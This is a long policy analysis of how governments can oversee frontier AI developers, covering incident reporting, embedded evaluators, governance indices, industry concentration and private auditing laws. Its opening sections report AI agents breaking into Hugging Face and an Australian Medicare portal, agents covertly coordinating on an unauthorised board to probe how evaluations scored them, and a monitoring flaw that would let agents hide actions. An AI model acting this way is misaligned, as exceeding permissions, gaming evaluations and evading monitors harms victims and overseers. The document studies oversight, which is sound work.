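Australia is considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI supports one. If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier than it did. Such a law would not have shortened the weeks before the company noticed. To do that, a state would have to require developers to monitor their agents. OpenAI now does this in real time during training, Kwon said, and it told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response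 to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

OpenAI could find the June breach in August only because it had kept records of what its agents did. In October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search these records, about 50 petabytes of data, with its own models doing much of the reading. CAISI's annual appropriation would pay for 20 days of this search. No existing testing body could do the search itself, but a law could require a developer to keep the records, search them and let inspectors check a sample.

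The documents also show how poorly a government can share information internally. Australia had launched an AI Safety Institute early in the year, but Services Australia still hadn't contacted it nine days after the email, when a member of the minister's staff asked about it. Officials also had their own reasons for secrecy, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

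### Hugging Face and the chain of discovery

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because Hugging Face had detected a separate attack. Hugging Face disclosed that attack on 16 July, a few days after it happened. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident (August 2026). It then began searching its records for similar cases. The review now goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

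By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Many of them might still not know if Hugging Face had been as slow to notice as Services Australia. In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet examined that claim.

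OpenAI also let in outside investigators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised, and more than half of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. The public knows this because the victim, the developer and the outside investigators disclosed it. Any of the three could have kept quiet, and a government with no right to the records would have had little evidence.

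### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could see much of what a cloud provider can't, including training data, monitoring records and early versions of a model.

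Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks or incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest of three tiers, where it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

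OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

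The evaluators can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Von Arx's objection is serious because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask until an employee mentions a problem.

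Even limited access has been useful. In a trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI. They found several weaknesses in its monitoring system, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

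A Danish employer sends its report straight to the tax office, and the worker can't edit it. The AI companies, by contrast, choose their evaluators, decide what the evaluators may see and have some control over what the evaluators publish. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest, because the factories they inspected hired and paid them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement at a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

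The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Random assignment would be hard to copy for AI, where only a few organisations have the skills and METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A central fund and repeat checks would be easier to copy. It would be simpler still for the EU's AI Office to ask OpenAI for all 61 pages, which it could do if its power to demand documents from model providers extends to internal monitoring.

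## Do indices of state capacity and regulatory quality show who can oversee frontier AI?

Britain and the United States score almost the same on regulatory quality, but the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and Britain has no comparable power over AI developers. Several organisations score nearly every country on how well its government works, and others rank countries on AI policy. If these scores showed which governments could control a company like OpenAI, researchers would have much less need to examine each agency's staff, budget and legal powers.

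### Twenty-one indicators and one dimension

Hanson and Sigman's general-purpose measure of state capacity combines 21 indicators and covers 177 states between 1960 and 2015. Some indicators are plain figures, such as tax revenue as a share of national income, soldiers per thousand people and how often a country holds a census. Others are expert ratings, for example of how well a bureaucracy recruits and trains its staff. Hanson and Sigman explain in *The State Capacity Dataset* that they mixed the two kinds because each has a weakness. Tax figures partly reflect how much politicians want to tax, and experts may rate a bureaucracy more generously when they know the economy has grown.

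Nobody can observe capacity itself, so the model treats it as a hidden quantity that affects all the indicators:

x(k,i,t) = c(k) + Σ λ(k,j) × y(j,i,t) + ε(k,i)

- x(k,i,t) is the value of indicator k for country i in year t, such as census frequency in Chile in 1990.
- y(j,i,t) is the country's hidden capacity on dimension j in that year.
- λ(k,j) is how much the indicator changes when capacity on that dimension rises by one point.
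- c(k) is the indicator's expected value when capacity is zero.
- ε(k,i) is the error, meaning whatever affects the indicator apart from capacity.
- Σ adds up the contributions of all the dimensions, from 1 to J.

Suppose there is only one dimension, and that c is 2 and λ is 0.5 for a rating of bureaucratic quality. A country with a capacity of 1 would then have an expected rating of 2.5, and one with a capacity of 2 would have an expected rating of 3. The model uses the ratings to estimate the capacities and the values of c and λ together.

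Hanson and Sigman expected to find three dimensions of state capacity (extractive, coercive and administrative), so they tried their model with one, two and three dimensions, using several separate runs each time. The runs consistently settled on the same answer with one dimension, but typically reached different answers with two or three. A conventional factor analysis also produced factors that matched none of the three expected dimensions. Hanson and Sigman concluded that the three kinds of capacity support each other so closely that these data cannot separate them.

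States may develop that way, but the data could also hide real differences. An expert who thinks well of a country may give high marks to its courts, tax office and civil service alike. The typical country had only 12 of the 21 indicators in a given year, which leaves little information for estimating three separate quantities. The model also uses the same λ for every country and year, so it can't represent a country where good tax collection doesn't go with good administration.

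The single score does predict things that a capable government should be able to do. In one experiment, researchers posted letters to invalid addresses in 159 countries and waited for the postal services to return them. Among countries of similar income, those scoring one point higher on capacity returned 21 percentage points more of the letters, about 69 days sooner. A government that returns letters promptly is probably competent at a lot of routine work, but testing an AI model for skill at cyberattacks isn't routine for any government. The scores also end eight years before Britain and the United States set up their AI institutes.

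### What the World Bank means by regulatory quality

Hanson and Sigman's score has a correlation of 0.86 with the World Bank's Regulatory Quality score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that agreement comes from shared inputs. For poorer countries, both measures use the same World Bank staff rating of how efficiently a government raises revenue.

Regulatory Quality is one of the six Worldwide Governance Indicators. The World Bank's *Regulatory Quality (RQ)* (2025) defines it as the perceived ability of a government to "design and implement policies and regulations that promote private sector development". An earlier World Bank definition referred to "sound" policies that "permit and promote" such development. The score is now based on sixteen sources, including surveys of company managers, ratings sold to investors and assessments by development banks.

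*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the World Bank combines its sources. The Bank first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.33. It then averages the answers to all the relevant questions from each source, so that a long questionnaire doesn't count for more than a short one. Finally, it uses an unobserved components model, which treats each source's score as a combination of the country's true quality of governance and an error. In the usual form of this model, a source whose typical error is half as large as another's gets four times the weight.

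The model estimates the errors largely from how far the sources disagree. That works well if they all measure the same thing. But if somebody added an accurate survey of how well governments test AI models, its results would probably differ from what managers think of customs offices. The model would treat much of the difference as error and give the survey little weight.

The World Bank revised its method in December 2025 and recalculated every score back to 1996. The old method fixed the world average at zero each year, so it could show whether a country had improved relative to others but not whether the whole world had. The new method lets the average change and adds a scale from 0 to 100 based on fixed benchmark countries. The World Bank also dropped sources produced solely by a national government, such as the US State Department's report on human trafficking. A question can now count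 towards two of the six indicators. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, this automatically raises the correlation between the two indicators' scores, which makes the indicators harder to tell apart.

Critics have long objected that Regulatory Quality measures friendliness to business, and many of the questions behind it support this. Managers report how much time they spend dealing with regulations and whether labour rules or taxes are an obstacle. Other questions concern price controls, tariffs and whether bureaucracy hinders business. The summary in QoG's *Variable*, a University of Gothenburg database entry, refers to "market-unfriendly policies" and the burdens of "excessive regulation". Requiring AI developers to delay a release for safety tests would add the kind of burden that lowers a government's score.

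The index also measures more than business-friendliness. One of its sources is the World Justice Project's rating of regulatory enforcement, which covers whether officials enforce rules effectively and without improper influence. Other questions cover whether competition law works and whether policy is unstable. An AI company would have reason to care about these too. Anthropic complained that the June order followed no published standard, which is close to what a survey of policy instability is meant to detect.

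A new law on frontier AI would hardly raise or lower the score. The World Economic Forum's survey of executives, one of the sixteen sources, contributes seven questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. If Britain's average answer on the burden of regulation fell from 5 to 4, that answer would fall from 0.67 to 0.50 on the common scale, and the average for the whole source would fall by only about 0.02. Even that small change would require executives across the economy to give lower ratings, and very few of them run AI laboratories.

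### Good procedure and impartial officials

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, scores how governments make rules rather than how businesses feel about them. Its Indicators of Regulatory Policy and Governance cover three practices: consulting the people affected, assessing a rule's likely impact beforehand, and checking later whether it worked. A government can earn up to four points for each practice, one each for how systematically it follows the practice, the quality of its method, openness, and oversight. "Oversight" means checking the officials who write the rules, so a government could earn that point without inspecting any companies.

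A government can follow good procedure and still miss the main issue. The European Commission published a full impact assessment with its proposed AI Act in April 2021, but governments and the European Parliament only added special rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The assessment therefore covered almost nothing of the part of the law that now governs OpenAI and Anthropic. The American order of June 2026 had neither a consultation nor an impact assessment, yet it worked within hours. It would rightly score poorly as rule-making on the OECD's indicators, which were never meant to measure whether a government could make such an order work.

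Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project, comes closer to measuring what went wrong in June. It asks experts on each country how far public officials respect the law. Answers run from 0, where arbitrary or biased administration is rampant, to 4, where it is very limited. A statistical model then adjusts for differences in how strictly experts mark. Hanson and Sigman include this measure among their 21 indicators, and it correlates at 0.80 with their overall score.

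A state needs impartial officials so that companies trust that obeying the rules will protect them. But officials can respect the law and still have very little power under it. AISI staff who test a model only with its developer's permission are not acting arbitrarily or with bias. The experts also judge the whole administration, from the police to the tax office, so the treatment of one AI company would barely affect a country's score.

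### Indices made for AI

Indices devoted to AI can also be poor guides to who can oversee it. The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition ranked 188 countries using scores for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government score included whether a country had a national AI strategy, data protection law and ethical principles for AI. The technology score rose with the size of the industry, including the number of AI companies worth more than $1 billion. Those companies may help a government deliver services, but it would also have to oversee them, so growth in the industry can raise a country's ranking while making its job as a regulator harder.

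The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 economies, measures whether a country is likely to benefit from AI. It gives equal weight to digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. The regulation and ethics part is based on how well a country's laws adapt to digital business and on the World Bank's score for government effectiveness, neither of which is specific to frontier AI. Because the index includes a World Bank score, comparing it with the World Bank's scores is partly circular.

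The first Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2024, focuses more on protecting people. Researchers in 138 countries looked for laws, government actions and work by universities, companies and civil society in 19 areas, including children's rights, labour protection, safety and impact assessment. Only a few of these areas concern a developer's conduct, and a law or project can count in a country's favour without evidence that it changed what a company did. The researchers also stopped collecting evidence in November 2023, the month Britain announced its AI institute.

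The newest of these indices is the OECD.AI Index. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, describes it as measuring how far countries have carried out the OECD's policy recommendations on trustworthy AI. It covers research, infrastructure, governance, access to AI and the wider policy environment, though the OECD warns that comparable data are scarce and policies change quickly. The index is a fair measure of a national AI programme, but a country could do well on most of it without having any officials who could test a frontier model.

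### Six countries compared

The World Bank scores in the table come from the pages *Germany* and *France* on HistorySaid, a website that republishes international statistics. The site dates the scores to 2025, but the World Bank's December 2025 edition stopped at 2024, so either they come from a later edition or the site has the year wrong. They are precise enough for a rough comparison.

| Country | Regulatory Quality | Oxford Insights rank, 2024 | IMF score, 2023 | Main powers over a frontier developer |
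|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2.35 | 2 | 0.80 | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools |
| United Kingdom | 1.50 | 5 | 0.73 | Tests by consent, through AISI |
| United States | 1.49 | 1 | 0.77 | Tests by consent; export orders on disputed legal grounds |
| Germany | 1.35 | 8 | 0.75 | Through the EU: documents, tests, restrictions and fines |
| France | 1.02 | 4 | 0.70 | The same as Germany |
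| China | Below zero in earlier editions | 23 | 0.64 | Security assessment and registration before many public launches |

All three indices rank Singapore first or second among the six and China last. Oxford Insights ranks France above Britain and Germany, while the other two indices rank it below both.

The last column follows a different order. Singapore has the best regulatory score in the world, but in 2025 it still had no law specifically regulating AI. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can also demand information about the training data and suspend a service. The Chinese government is mainly concerned about political content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so they would have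 done little to prevent a testing accident like the Hugging Face break-in. But they serve the government's own aims, and they give it a means of keeping a chatbot off the market, which Britain lacks.

Germany and France have the same powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act, because the European Commission enforces those rules for both. The gap of a third of a point between their scores makes no difference to that enforcement. National authorities keep powers under other laws, and a country can use these without a high score. Italy, which scored well below France in earlier World Bank editions, became the first Western country to block ChatGPT when its data protection authority acted in March 2023. OpenAI made changes and restored the service about a month later.

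The indices are better at showing which countries will try to build expertise at all. The first members of the international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All except Kenya usually score well above the world average for regulatory quality. A low score is therefore a reasonable warning that a government may struggle to set up a technical agency, though even a high score doesn't show what that agency will be able to make a company do.

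### Explaining AI policy instead of ranking it

Two groups of researchers have compared governments' AI policies directly and looked for the conditions behind them. Both used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases that looks for combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome. It suits questions such as whether money matters only when a certain party is in power.

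*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) studied 385 AI bills introduced in the 50 US states and compared each state's activity with its income, poverty, age structure, governor's party and voting record. A Democratic-leaning electorate combined with a younger population was associated with many bills, as was high income combined with a Democratic governor. States tended to have few bills if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, or an older population combined with either low income or a Republican governor.

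They concluded that some states lack the money and institutions to make AI policy, while others could act but object to regulation on principle. For bills that would set up general AI governance, both successful combinations of conditions included high income, but high income wasn't enough on its own. Bills to protect individuals depended more on party politics.

This is useful evidence that capacity and willingness can vary separately, but it concerns a very early stage of policy. A legislator can introduce a bill without any inspectors, budget or support from colleagues. Republican Texas enacted a broad AI law in 2025, while many bills in Democratic states failed. The coding is also inconsistent. Virginia, which had a Republican governor throughout 2025, appears under Republican governors in the results for transparency bills and under Democratic governors in those for governance bills.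 But California, New York and Illinois, which have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, all belong to both of the combinations that went with many bills. The pattern may therefore hold for frontier AI too, although three states are too few to show it.

*Destined for Balance?* (Sun and Chen, 2025) examines why some countries govern AI centrally while others spread the job among local governments, companies and researchers. It covers the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia. For each country, it combines counts of national and local AI policies, a score for how active companies, universities and civil society are, and counts of open models, datasets and developer communities. It then compares the result with national income, research strength and the level of ethical risk.

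Each country received a score from 0 to 1 for how far it belonged to the "decentralised" group, and similar scores for the conditions. High income combined with strong AI research usually went with decentralised governance. To measure how reliably, the method takes the smaller of each country's two scores, for the conditions and for the outcome, and divides the total by the sum of the condition scores:

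consistency = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X

Here the total is 2.91 and the sum is 3.38, and dividing the first by the second gives a consistency of 0.86. Most of the shortfall comes from Singapore, which scores 0.52 on the conditions and 0.18 on decentralisation. Rich countries with weaker research tended to govern AI more centrally, as did countries that combined weak research with high ethical risk. When Sun and Chen raised the minimum consistency from 0.80 to 0.85, the path to decentralisation held only for countries that also had high ethical risk, so they describe the original result as not robust.

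Surprisingly, China scores as the most decentralised of the eight at 0.97, ahead of the United States at 0.88. Chinese provinces and cities publish many AI policies, and Chinese companies release many open models. But a city can write an AI plan while the central government keeps the power to decide which chatbots may launch. Singapore, a city-state with no provinces, could hardly score well on local policies even if its government shared power freely. The study measures how many organisations take part in AI policy, which is weak evidence of who can stop a developer.

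Sun and Chen also use national income as a proxy for Mann's infrastructural power. The United States, Germany, France and Singapore all receive the maximum score of 1 on this measure. That may be reasonable for comparing them with India, but it doesn't distinguish the four from one another.

### Why the parts separate within one policy area

A comparison of 160 countries includes states as different as Denmark and Somalia. Somalia has weaker courts, tax collection, statistics and public services than Denmark, so a single dimension captures most of the difference. Nearly all the governments that might oversee frontier AI are near the high end of that range, where general capacity varies much less and each state's particular strengths matter more.

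The correlation between Hanson and Sigman's score and Regulatory Quality is 0.86, but it would fall to about 0.39 within a group of countries that had only a quarter of the usual spread in capacity, if the relationship and the errors stayed the same. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, makes narrower comparisons by subtracting the median score of a country's income group from the country's own score, according to MCC's *Regulatory quality indicator*. That prevents a poor country from losing out just for being poor, but it can't make the remaining differences more precise.

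National scores also average out differences between agencies. Suppose that an agency's legal powers and its technical skill each depend partly on the general quality of the government and partly on separate chance events in the agency's own history. If the effects of these events had twice the standard deviation of the effect of general quality, the correlation between powers and skill across individual agencies worldwide would be only 0.2. If each country had 100 such agencies, most of the chance effects would cancel out in the national averages, and the correlation between those averages would be 0.96. Within one country, where all agencies share the same general quality of government, powers and skill would be uncorrelated.

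The sociologist W. S. Robinson demonstrated this problem in 1950 using the 1930 US census. Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, but states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was high. A researcher who knew only the state averages would have concluded that immigrants were less likely to be illiterate.

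AI oversight is a single policy area with a few very young agencies, so strengths and weaknesses don't average out across many institutions. Older regulators have had decades in which new legal powers could lead to more staff, and experienced staff could show legislators which powers were missing. The AI bodies got their staff and legal powers separately, from different people, so Britain has many testers without legal powers, while the EU has strong powers and few testers.

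These arrangements also change faster than the indices do. The World Bank carries a survey's last result forward when there is no new edition, and some of its sources appear only every three years or so. CAISI lost much of its influence within a few months in 2026, while the federal courts, tax service and statistical agencies that shape America's national scores changed little. The World Bank warns that its scores are often too coarse for designing particular reforms, and recommends more detailed evidence about the country concerned.

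## Does it help or hurt the state that so few firms build frontier AI?

Most theories of state capacity describe governments that face millions of scattered people. A tax office, for example, has to find the people who earn money before it can make them pay. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count between five and ten American companies that build frontier AI. The government can easily find so few companies, but how easily it can govern them depends partly on how much it needs them.

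### Regulating companies rather than models

Dean Ball, who wrote the paper before becoming a White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, want legislation to apply to large developers as companies, whichever models they are building. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to this year.

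Many proposals would instead regulate models based on the amount of computing used to train them. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons through a problem before answering. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used too little computing for the bill to have covered it. Officials would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. A law triggered by dangerous abilities would not require officials to measure computing, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

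Rules for companies can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages a monitoring system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it. American law therefore applies many banking rules to the institution and most drug rules to the product.

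A developer might try to escape regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat such companies as one, and with so few frontier developers, officials would probably notice the attempt.

Having few firms to oversee also lets a regulator concentrate its staff. The US tax authority has roughly 2,000 individual returns for each employee. If ten companies build frontier models, the AI Office's 36 evaluators amount to more than three per company, though a frontier developer takes far more work than a taxpayer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that frontier AI is fairly visible to the law without a huge increase in state capacity. The state can tell who the developers are, but what they do is harder to see, as Australia learned when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal.

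### What a few large firms can do to a government

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in a market democracy. Companies decide where to invest and whom to employ. Officials can't order them to invest or hire, but voters blame officials when the economy weakens. Politicians therefore consider what business wants even when no one lobbies them.

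Lindblom was writing about business in general, and the influence of business varies. American companies lost a series of fights over pollution and consumer safety around 1970. Frontier AI differs because one company's decision may be enough to worry a government. Hardly anyone notices if one of 10,000 restaurants closes over a hygiene rule, but if one of five frontier developers withholds its best model from a country, ministers will soon hear from banks, universities and the armed forces. The threat to withhold a model is much weaker if a rival sells one just as good.

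The economist George Stigler gave another reason to worry about having so few firms in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, such as licences that keep out newcomers. Suppose a weak rule costs each of 300 million people $1 and earns three companies $100 million each. The public loses as much as the companies gain, but each person has little reason to fight over $1, while each company can profitably spend millions on lobbying.

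Public attention can limit firms' influence over the rules. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied disputes over corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because few voters cared and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. They had more trouble over executive pay, which made voters angry. Frontier AI raises both kinds of issue. The attack on Hugging Face made headlines around the world, but the criteria for approving an AI auditor are unlikely to attract much attention.

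Even when the public pays attention, it may side with the company. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that platform firms such as Amazon and Uber gain political power from consumers who rely on them. When New York's mayor proposed limiting Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a feature to its app showing customers the long waits they could expect. The city backed down, though it imposed a limit three years later. Culpepper and Thelen expect this alliance to weaken when people think of themselves as citizens rather than consumers, as they may after a privacy scandal. Both effects apply to AI developers. After the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's Fable offline in June 2026, the lawsuit came from a customer, but that summer's break-ins also gave people reasons to want tighter control.

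### Two arrows

Lindvall and Teorell use two arrows to distinguish capacity from autonomy. Arrow *a* runs from the state to society, and the state has capacity if *a* is greater than zero. Arrow *b* runs from society to the state, and the state is fully autonomous if *b* is zero.

They compare this to judicial independence. An independent judge decides cases on her own view of the evidence, and others carry out her rulings. A judge who takes orders lacks autonomy, and one whom everyone ignores lacks influence.

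A government that buys AI models can strengthen both arrows at once. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. A customer that large can set conditions on what it buys. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. Developers that wanted government business would then have a reason to accept testing, which would raise *a* without new fines or inspectors.

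But once tax officials and soldiers depend on a model, suspending it disrupts the government's own work. The developer may not need to lobby, because the agencies that use the model will object first. The arrow back to the state, *b*, grows as more offices adopt the product. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February 2026 is evidence that a government can drop a supplier, at least when it has others. The pressure from senior officials that June to help Anthropic restore access suggests that dropping one can be hard, but nobody has shown that the government's own use of the models was the reason for that pressure.

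Influence of this kind isn't necessarily capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser has to explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and helped cause it.

An earlier version of California's SB 813, a 2026 law on private AI auditors, would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The law that passed instead leaves the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

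The bill did move towards what a business lobby wanted, and the lobby had openly asked for changes. But the committee's staff also saw some merit in the objection and suggested working groups themselves, and nobody has shown that the commission would have served the public better. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, still opposed the law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On this evidence, the charge of capture fails Carpenter and Moss's test. Culpepper's quiet politics describes the risk better, because the working groups will settle technical questions that few voters follow.

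### Close ties with industry

Peter Evans argued in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) that close ties with business can make a state more capable. He examined how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries. South Korea came closest to what he recommended, which was skilled officials who had goals of their own and regular contact with the companies that had to carry out the plans. Officials need that contact to learn what companies can do, but without a shared purpose among themselves they are likely to end up serving the companies.

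AISI, which recruits from AI companies and tests their models with their consent, has some of this embedded autonomy. But in July 2025 the department that then housed AISI signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered investment, the use of AI in public services, and more sharing of technical information with the institute. If ministers want the investment enough, they may be reluctant to press the company about safety.

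Evans's theory also fits regulation less well than industrial policy. Korean officials and companies both wanted the industry to grow, but a safety regulator sometimes has to stop a company from doing something profitable. The Korean government also had leverage over companies because it initially controlled much of the credit they needed. It lost that leverage as the large conglomerates grew and needed its help less. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money privately, so governments start without this leverage.

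### Borrowing capacity from private auditors

A government short of specialists can require AI companies to hire them. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law. The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the job. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes significant departures from the requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. The state's attorney general and emergency agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

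OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Its main weakness is that each company writes its own plan, so a developer could get a good audit by following an undemanding one.

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register for anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the system at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

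SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A verifier may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from the AI system, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

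That last provision is a milder version of an idea from Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813. He proposed that developers who opt into oversight by government-approved private bodies gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Suppose a developer expects to lose $200 million in such lawsuits and an audit costs $5 million. Full protection would be worth 40 times the price of the audit. Under SB 813, the audit would pay for itself only if it cut the expected losses by at least 2.5%. That threshold is low, so some companies may volunteer, but those that expect an embarrassing result have good reason not to.

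The simplest case for outside auditors is that companies shouldn't grade their own homework, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, put it in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Auditors could also add to the state's capacity. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as relying on companies' expertise to manage risks while letting public bodies verify the companies' claims. Private auditors could do much of that checking without being bound by government pay limits, and could learn from working with several developers.

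In November, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended going further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set the baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had proposed a similar market in licensed private regulators in 2019 with Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. The recommendations have no legal force unless legislators adopt them.

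| | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | Access to the audit report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | Yearly reports on verifiers' methods and funding |
| California recommendations | Yes | Possibly the state | Unredacted findings |
| Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft | Yes, twice a year | The developer, from verifiers licensed by CAISI | Audit results, sent to CAISI |

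### Who checks the auditors?

Business groups that opposed AB 1405 told legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked common procedures and enough auditors. These groups had an interest in delay, but the shortage is real. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

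Newsom's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, and Anthropic has proposed pooled or government funding so that an evaluator doesn't depend on any one developer. Either change would remove part of the conflict of interest that made pollution audits in Gujarat unreliable.

The state would still need people who can recognise a bad audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulating AI. The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later found that FAA staff had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Delegation let the FAA certify more with fewer engineers, but those engineers had to be good enough to question Boeing's.

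Financial auditing gives some idea of what it would cost to inspect AI auditors. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board's 2025 budget was about $400 million, roughly 40 times CAISI's appropriation. Inspecting a handful of AI auditors would cost much less, because the board oversees audits of thousands of companies. But SB 813 appropriates no money. The November recommendations include a surcharge on auditors' fees, but the money would go to a public computing service.

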